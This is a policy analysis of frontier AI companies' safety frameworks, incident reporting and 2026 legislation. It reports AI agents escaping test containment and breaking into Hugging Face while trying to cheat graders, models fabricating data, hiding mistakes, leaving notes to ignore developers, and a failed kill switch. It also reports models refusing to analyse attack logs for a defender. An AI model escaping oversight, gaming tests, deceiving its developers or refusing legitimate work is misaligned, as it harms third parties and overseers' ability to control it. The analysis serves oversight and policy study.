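OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* covers one kind of third-party notice. OpenAI privately tells software makers about flaws it finds in their products, usually through their security email addresses or private reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. This helps the makers fix their products, but an organisation that a model has already broken into also needs to know what the model accessed or changed.

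#### Sharing between companies

The incident rules in California, New York and the EU require companies to report incidents to authorities, but not to alert one another. Another developer may be using the same software, contractor or testing method that caused an incident, and a quick warning would let it check its own systems before the same thing happened there.

California can send incident reports to the federal government and other state agencies, and New York's office can share them with other government bodies. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests. Their annual summaries will combine incidents and leave out companies' names, which protects trade secrets but may remove technical details that other developers need. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions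 Code*. A developer that relied on the summary could learn of an incident from early 2026 almost a year late.

OpenAI's public reports reach rivals sooner. The company says it wants to develop more objective disclosure criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. Until others adopt similar rules, the company that discloses the most may look the least safe, which gives its competitors a reason not to disclose. A shared deadline would reduce that disadvantage. Companies could also send urgent technical warnings through a confidential channel and publish a fuller account after everyone affected has fixed the problem.

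## How the plans worked in the incidents of 2026

In 2026, models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were testing entered other organisations' computer systems. These incidents are the best evidence so far of how the companies' safeguards and response plans work in practice. OpenAI has published the most detailed account of its own failures, so its record is the easiest to criticise.

### The Hugging Face break-in

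In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never planned to release. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test and tried to isolate the models from the internet. The models got past the containment and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find answers to the test.

Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face told law enforcement.

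| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents using the internet without permission during training |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shuts the service down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
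| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement, without knowing who is responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems |
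| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face detected the attack first and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said its own security team had discovered the suspicious activity. The team did discover it in an alert on 19 July, but the break-in had ended six days earlier and Hugging Face had already announced it.

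Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. Nearly all of the delay came earlier, while OpenAI did not know that its models were responsible. Shorter reporting deadlines would have made little difference, because they are generally counted from when a company discovers an incident.

OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly whether it notified any authority itself. It may not have had to under California's law, where the duty to report mostly depends on injury or catastrophic risk. Two members of Congress cited the break-in when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. But as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, the bill would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so it would not have required OpenAI to report the break-in.

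The incident also exposed a weakness in trusted access, which an organisation needs to have before it is attacked. Hugging Face tried to use two of Anthropic's models to analyse the attack, but they refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with public weights. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its own trusted access programme only after the attack.

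### What the investigation found

OpenAI concluded that the models were trying to cheat on the test and had no wider aim. It blamed an unusual combination of circumstances in which some tasks were impossible, the models kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned goal. Training had probably contributed too. Staff reviewed records of the models' reasoning and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the incident. In one case, training had rewarded a model for copying a hidden answer.

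The agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and saw a limited amount of its internal data. They also took over parts of OpenAI's research systems and used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

Monitoring could probably have stopped the agents much sooner. The models' written reasoning openly described attempts to fool the software that graded them. OpenAI later ran its Auto-Review tool on records of the incident and found it would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. In another experiment, the models were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they had ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software.

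OpenAI ran both checks with hindsight. Even a hundredfold improvement can leave a lot of risk. For example, if one run in 100 had led to a break-in, the rate would fall to one in 10,000, and a company doing 100,000 runs could still expect about ten break-ins.

OpenAI's monitoring did not cover the research model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on staff use of frontier models and on its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. OpenAI also had to choose its precautions for the July test before it knew how dangerous the models were, because the test was meant to find that out.

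The Preparedness Framework did not solve this problem, because its safeguards for development apply only to models rated Critical, and neither model in the break-in had that rating.

Outsiders mostly became involved afterwards. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research studied the models' behaviour and published their own report. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversaw the company's review.

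Shutting down the research model also took longer than expected. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with it and closely related models had stopped, and the company had restricted access to the weights. On 29 July, the company shut down another version that it had missed.

### The August pause

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then restarted them individually under stricter controls. Further pauses followed on 7 August, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that Astra might have Critical hacking capabilities.

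On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned training run, but Fortune (2026) reports that smaller runs and tests continued. OpenAI appears to have resumed very large-scale training by November, when METR's first task at the company was to examine its largest reinforcement learning run so far.

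During the pause, OpenAI extended its monitoring. Small detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. It requires the system for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

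OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. OpenAI says it will not pass this cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, but it has since delayed part of a model's training to improve security.

OpenAI's practice of starting with limited staff use worked better in another case that summer. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI had trained to work on tasks for long periods. The few employees who used it saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to write new tests.

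### OpenAI's six further disclosures

On 16 September, OpenAI published reports on six more cases of misbehaviour. Fried and Sabin describe models that hid mistakes, invented data or uploaded files to public websites without permission. In one case, an unreleased model from the Astra family left itself notes that included directions to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such notes. Another model looked for leaked access keys and then made up a company's earnings when it could not find the real figures.

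Better isolation should have prevented the uploads, and closer monitoring should have caught the deception. In one of the six cases, agents exchanged messages between supposedly separate training environments, which resembles behaviour OpenAI had already described in its Hugging Face report. That behaviour began in May, so an earlier investigation might have given OpenAI warning before July.

None of the six incidents seems to have caused the kind of harm that triggers a legal duty to report, so the public might never have heard of them without OpenAI's voluntary procedure.

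More cases have emerged since. On 25 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. 日本時事新聞 lists another disclosure under the new procedure, about a model in training that took data from a government statistics site without authorisation.

### The September escape and the wider pause

On 20 September, a model got past OpenAI's containment again. It was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web for a search task, but it reached the live internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI had upgraded its security after the July break-in, but the upgrades were not enough.

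This time the monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and someone began investigating three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), and the run continued for about two and a half hours. That was roughly five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rule allows for an unresolved alert.

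OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026). This pause was wider than the one in August, which mainly covered reinforcement learning on models intended for release. The wider pause ended on 1 October, after OpenAI investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers of its systems.

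The public heard about the escape within six days. That was fast enough to meet even the shortest deadline in OpenAI's new disclosure procedure.

### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. It had found the first evidence after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

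The isolation of the tests should have prevented these break-ins. The models' training could also have stopped them, because there were signs that the systems were real. Anthropic judged that the models had dismissed those signs and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Partly because of the incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in August, but its policy still has no capability threshold for hacking.

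Government testers may have found related behaviour independently. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* mentions that the UK AI Security Institute found 19 instances in which Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted attacks.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express followed in September with a report on Google's case, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Neither company appears to have published an account as detailed as OpenAI's, so it is hard to tell how quickly they noticed or disclosed the break-ins.

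| Incident | What should have stopped it | What caught it | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, July | Isolation from the internet; monitoring of the models' reasoning | Hugging Face's security team | 5 days from Hugging Face, 10 from OpenAI |
| OpenAI: six cases disclosed on 16 September | Isolation, monitoring and training against deception | Apparently OpenAI's own checks | Up to about 11 months |
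| OpenAI: 20 September | Isolation from the internet; automatic shutdown | OpenAI's monitoring, then its staff | Within 6 days |
| Anthropic: four cases | Isolation from the internet; the models' own training | Apparently a later review by Anthropic | Unclear |
| Meta and Google | Isolation of the tests | Unclear | Unclear |

### What OpenAI has changed since September

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It separates them from the internet with several barriers, and continually uses its strongest models to look for ways through so that staff can fix any gaps. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, they alert the security team and stop the job automatically.

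OpenAI also has a central system for stopping research jobs, called Control Room, which it announced on 9 November, according to its *Safety* news page. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the shared systems that run the models, so researchers do not have to build a stop function into each of their programs. If Control Room fails, frontier models' output stops too. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the shared systems store a job's permission to run for a short time before checking it again. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

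With these controls, the September escape could have ended in about 16 minutes, with up to 15 minutes to detect it and less than one to stop it. Control Room should also make it harder to overlook a running model, a mistake OpenAI made in July.

These changes apply mainly to research and give less protection once employees start using a model outside the isolated environment. OpenAI now investigates every safeguard failure, even if no one was harmed. If staff disagree about making an incident public, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

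#### Safety cases

On 28 September, during the wider pause, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses how developers could apply them to frontier AI.

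A capability threshold sets the point at which a company needs safeguards. In a safety case, the company has to show why those safeguards are good enough and state its assumptions so that others can check them. OpenAI wants documentation of this kind before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations, and investigations of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because models can develop unexpected behaviour as they become more capable.

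OpenAI already had a safety case for the training run that went wrong on 20 September. The safety case rested on two assumptions, that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. But the safety case, at least as OpenAI summarised it, did not include an equally important assumption, that a person or an automated system would stop the run soon after the alert. A reviewer could have asked for evidence of that, such as the results of a recent shutdown test.

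#### The unfinished rewrite

As of early December, OpenAI does not seem to have published its planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, and its guidelines for safety cases refer to another framework that it is still writing. Many of OpenAI's strictest current rules are therefore in blog posts rather than in the Preparedness Framework.

### Missing controls or unexpected capabilities

Many security experts think basic precautions could have prevented a lot of these incidents, according to Fried and Sabin. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity veteran quoted by Tom's Hardware, called the Hugging Face break-in a control failure and said the model "was not fully contained in a sandbox". In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach also finds it unconvincing to blame only the model, because its tools, permissions and security determine what it can do.

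The timeline supports them. OpenAI had warnings in May and June, restarted its tests two days after discovering a serious compromise, and had not turned on monitoring that could probably have caught the agents. Some of its later fixes, such as giving accounts fewer permanent privileges, have been standard security advice for years. OpenAI itself now argues in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that governments should require developers to secure the systems they control.

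The other explanation is that models improved faster than the companies expected. The agents in the July break-in found previously unknown software flaws and shared their discoveries with one another. OpenAI calls the break-in the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google make it less likely that one careless team was to blame, though the companies may all have wrongly treated tests as safer than public releases.

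Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the cause was "a combination" of inadequate controls and unexpectedly fast progress. That seems right, though the two causes explain different parts of what happened. Better hacking skills help explain how the agents got out in July, but not why staff let the test continue after an alert or why Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Security teams also routinely plan for unknown flaws by adding further barriers and watching for intruders who get through the first.

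The policies also contributed, because they tied precautions to abilities that the companies had not yet measured. Testing a model's hacking skills can be dangerous before anyone knows the result, especially with the model's safeguards turned off. It would be safer to prepare each test as if the model had already reached the next threshold. This would cost more and delay some research, but OpenAI has accepted both since July.

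Surprise is a much weaker explanation for the September escape, because by then OpenAI knew that its models could get past containment and had spent two months strengthening its defences. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the "kill switch" failed. A realistic drill, of the kind OpenAI's 2023 framework had provided for, might have revealed that fault before the escape.

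## How far the commitments bind the companies

Companies can change the safety policies they write for themselves. Anthropic's board has the final say on changes to its policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot veto them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

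People may not notice a policy change even when a company publishes it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define each new safety level before it built models that needed the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections and without a full definition of ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company's version history page did not highlight the change, although a marked-up copy linked from the page showed it. Anthropic has since become more open about revisions. Its August 2026 Risk Report has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including changes to two capability thresholds.

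### The dropped commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the company would have to stop.

Anthropic's commitment to pause had an exception, which GovAI traces through the policy's versions. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. The much broader 2024 exception let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers believed the commitment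 was unconditional.

The February 2026 rewrite removed the commitment and separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections, but it no longer promises to reach the stronger ones by itself. Under the old policy, it started from strict future safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and will add to them if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. An appendix sets out three situations:

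| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
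| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these rows requires a delay in the situation Anthropic worries about most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The first two also depend on evidence about other companies' unreleased models and safeguards, and Anthropic admits it will often lack enough information. It can still choose to pause in any circumstances, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

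Anthropic also decides whether its own model is highly capable. In August, it concluded that its July models had not crossed an early warning threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from these models were low, but considered it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. Two weeks after this review, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If that part is the threshold for automated research, the promises about competitors could now apply for the first time.

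### The case for the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023. He has a stake in Anthropic's success because he works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, but he has criticised the old policy in unusual detail.

Karnofsky wanted the policies to push companies to build safeguards, give governments tested practices they could turn into law, and help people agree on how dangerous the models were. He says a voluntary pause was never a main goal. He thinks unilateral commitments to pause were a mistake from the start and regrets that the original policy gave such a strong impression of making them.

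His most persuasive argument is about incentives. Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it would have to adopt extremely expensive safeguards or stop, so staff had a reason to conclude that the model fell just short. Without that requirement, they can describe the danger more honestly.

The evidence was often unclear, which left room for such pressure. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but its results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

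Karnofsky also argues that a commitment works best when it is difficult but achievable. The old policy made Anthropic much better at blocking attempts to get help with biological weapons, which required many teams to cooperate. By contrast, he sees no realistic way for Anthropic to protect its models from the most capable states within about two years without pausing or drastically cutting back its work. Anthropic's leaders thought it might need that protection by then. He expects that pausing alone in the current political climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals. But he thinks a pause could be right in some future circumstances, which he has described in a private document.

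One early result supports his view of achievable goals. In February, Anthropic set a target of building an internal method for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such workarounds. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the work on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the target and judged the result, so this is better evidence that such goals motivate its staff than that the goals are demanding enough.

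### The charge of a broken promise

Critics say many people reasonably relied on the old commitment. Some recall Anthropic employees repeatedly telling them that the policy bound the company, and others say people chose jobs partly on that basis. Karnofsky replies that he always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically and has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom.

The footnote weakens the charge, since the text did allow Anthropic to lower its safeguards. But Anthropic removed the commitment in advance instead of using the exception. The exception required it to point to a rival that was passing a threshold without equivalent protections, and then press the government to respond. Anthropic's current policy says that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky argues that waiting would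 have kept staff working towards goals they could not reach. That is a good reason to revise the goals, but less clearly a reason to drop the commitment to pause before anyone had tested it.

Some critics doubt that a company can be called cautious if it moves as fast as its incautious rivals. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher extends this criticism to Google, OpenAI and xAI. She blames competition rather than negligence, because any company that slows down loses ground to those that don't. The pressure to weaken commitments therefore grows with the money at stake, and the companies themselves judge whether they have kept their own rules.

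GovAI's assessment, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, was "rather negative" at first but became more positive. They compare three choices. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, which would have tempted it to play down how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer more transparency. They prefer the third choice, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

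They still see a real loss, because releasing a model in breach of a promise to pause would have caused a public outcry, and they doubt that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk would do the same. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They think Anthropic could have promised more without much sacrifice, for example minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability.

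In some respects, Anthropic has since done more than its policy requires. In October it began giving a team from METR "employee-like access" and said METR would publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company could withdraw that access without breaking the policy.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though its stricter rules remain the default. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the risks have changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment and conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

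This clause is easier to monitor than Anthropic's appendix because OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any adjustment it makes. It does not appear to have announced one. The clause also takes effect only after a rival has released something, whereas Anthropic changed its policy because of what rivals might do.

The weak point is the test of overall risk, which OpenAI applies itself. If a rival's model already helps people carry out serious cyberattacks, OpenAI could argue that a second model with similar abilities adds little danger, and a third company could then say the same about its own. The danger added by each model might look small, but attackers would end up with several models to choose from, and no single developer could cut them off.

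### Reporting violations inside the company

Employees will often be the first to know if a company breaks its own policy. Anthropic lets staff report suspected violations anonymously or under their own names, with a choice of recipients. It promises to investigate promptly, correct confirmed problems and protect the person who reported them. The board receives a summary of all reports every quarter. If Anthropic confirms a violation that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but telling the public is optional.

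Anthropic has improved its procedure for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer, who receives many of the other reports. In December 2025 such complaints went to Anthropic's president, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). At least one recipient must now be a board member. Since early 2026, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

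AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, counted Anthropic as the second major developer to do so, after OpenAI in October 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had published nothing or only fragments. AIWI also cites figures from the US securities regulator for 2021, when about 75% of successful whistleblowers had first raised their concerns internally, but people who had done so made up 95% of documented retaliation cases. The two figures cover different groups, so they don't measure the added risk precisely, but they suggest that reporting internally can be risky and that protection matters.

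California's SB 53 gives some of these protections legal force. It bans retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must offer an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to directors and officers. An engineer with no safety duties who reported the same problem might have to rely on other laws.

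### Checking whether Anthropic followed its policy

Roughly once a year, Anthropic has to commission an outside review of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer checks matters such as whether Risk Reports appeared on time and whether the right people approved them. The policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from the review, so Anthropic could pass even if a report's reasoning was poor. For example, the staff survey that METR criticised in April would not count against the company as long as the executives had approved the report that relied on it.

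Anthropic does not appear to have published the findings of any of these outside reviews. The most detailed public record is its own account from October 2024, in which Anthropic admitted to four shortfalls during the policy's first year:

| What the policy required | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Tests at least every three months | Finished one round three days late |
| Specified tasks for measuring autonomy | Used different tasks without updating the policy |
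| Serious attempts to bring out a model's full abilities | Left out some basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step |
| A safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale | Did not design the tests in one field to establish it |

Anthropic judged that all four breaches posed minimal risk. The third is the most worrying, because a test that does not bring out a model's full abilities can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic also relaxed some of the rules it had broken, extending the interval between tests to six months and dropping the fixed safety margin. One of its reasons was that rushing the tests made them worse, but a company that writes its own rules can always respond to a breach by relaxing the rule.

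A much larger lapse emerged in August 2026. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months, and that the company downgraded its February verdict as a result. Anthropic promises to maintain these filters as part of its ASL-3 protections, and the gap apparently already existed when it wrote the February report. Anthropic's duty to disclose changes in its safeguards worked, though late, whereas a purely procedural check might never have found the gap.

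### What the laws add

California, New York and the EU have turned part of this voluntary system into law. Each requires large developers to write a safety framework and can fine them for not following it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Developers of the same size | Companies that sign the Code and offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
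| Must the company publish it? | Yes | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | A summary, where this is needed to assess or reduce risk; the AI Office receives the framework |
| Must the company follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a commitment under the Code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
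| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office overseeing developers | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Public penalties by early December 2026 | Apparently none | Not yet in effect | Apparently none; power to fine began on 2 August 2026 |

The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it when it appeared in July 2025. The AI Act still binds companies that don't sign, and they have to show in some other way that they manage the same risks. The fines are for breaches of the Act, but a company that signs the Code and then ignores it will find it harder to show that it complies with the Act.

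For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, a 3% fine is €600 million. California's maximum fine for one violation would be trivial for the same company, so SB 53 probably works mainly through publicity and the threat of investigation.

None of these laws sets a fixed level of risk that every model must stay below. California mostly leaves the content of the safeguards to the developer. It also lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic's February rewrite came after SB 53 took effect, and the law gave California no obvious power to prevent it. The EU goes further, because signatories of the Code must judge the risk acceptable before they proceed and defend that judgement to the AI Office.

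A company's duty to follow its own policy also depends on how clearly the policy is worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act independently for long periods. California does not appear to have acted publicly on the complaint. A company that writes "may" instead of "will" avoids this kind of dispute because it hasn't committed to doing anything.

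### Why companies keep two documents

Anthropic's safety policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. SB 53's definition includes much smaller disasters. Anthropic wants its policy to concentrate on the extreme cases, so it deals with the legal definition in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

Companies probably also have a legal reason to keep two documents. Any ambitious promise in a single document could become grounds for a fine, so a second document lets the company keep the enforceable text narrow. This may encourage companies to continue publishing ambitious goals, but readers could easily mistake those goals for binding commitments.

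OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law, while its Frontier Governance Framework applies "relevant parts" of that approach to particular legal duties. Only the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to outside testing when the company decides a release warrants it. If OpenAI made that decision and then skipped the testing, it would break the Preparedness Framework but not the wording of the Frontier Governance Framework. California might still have a case if OpenAI had made a misleading statement about its safeguards, or if a court treated the two documents as one framework.

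The compliance framework also covers manipulation and smaller disasters, which the other framework does not. Some of OpenAI's strictest recent rules, such as its 30-minute limit for unresolved alerts, are in neither document, so OpenAI could drop them without amending either. It is unclear whether a regulator could enforce them.

### The federal proposals

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they would not override stronger state laws. None has passed.

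| Proposal | Outside testing | Release of models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Creates a system of evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | The government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Creates a system of evaluations | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Places government evaluators inside AI companies | The government could block a dangerous model and limit how fast capabilities grow |

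The MONITOR Act would make the biggest change to release decisions, because a developer would have to wait for the government's answer before releasing a model. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could generally release a model unless the government stepped in, so such a regulator might miss a dangerous one.

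The SAFE AI Act would reach further into development by letting government evaluators inside a company see models that it never releases. The company could not choose these evaluators, whereas OpenAI chose its own for its pilot. Developers would also be liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which might have given Hugging Face a clearer claim against OpenAI after the July break-in. But most of the measures would start 18 months after the act became law, so if that happened in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028.

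GovAI had argued that if Anthropic cannot act safely alone, it should push harder for regulation. By October, a draft bill from Anthropic had leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Unlike the three proposals in Congress, it would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure it was better than passing nothing.

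Anthropic's chief executive has continued to call for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for it and argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold the model back. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

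## How the companies' policies compare

The table shows what the seven core companies promise on each of the five safeguards. "Firm" means the company says it will do something, "conditional" means it says it will do so only in certain circumstances, and "discretionary" means it can choose whether to. The entries for Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon describe their 2025 policies and are based largely on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

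| Company | Outside review and testing | Information for governments | Control over access | Protection of weights | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yearly check of procedures: firm. Review of risk reports: conditional | No promise of notice at a threshold | Keep current filters, with exemptions for vetted users: firm | Keep ASL-3 security: firm | Internal procedures promised in 2025; current position unclear |
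| OpenAI | Testing if a release warrants it: conditional | May consult officials: discretionary | Safeguards before releasing a High model: conditional. Vetting users: discretionary | List of controls, with audits: firm | Detect, contain and investigate: firm. Retrospective: discretionary |
| Google DeepMind | Outside help "as needed": discretionary | Aims to report unmitigated risks: conditional | Review of safeguards before releasing a model at a threshold: conditional | Recommended security levels: discretionary | Round-the-clock response recommended: discretionary |
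| Meta | Outside experts "where relevant": discretionary | Seoul pledge to share "as appropriate": discretionary | Only a few experts may use a critical-risk model: conditional | Prevent theft where feasible and practicable: conditional | Little or no detail |
| xAI | May show outside testers unredacted documents: discretionary | "May notify" law enforcement: discretionary | Refusals and monitoring, not tied to thresholds: discretionary | Stop attackers without state backing: firm aim, little detail | Detailed steps, all optional: discretionary |
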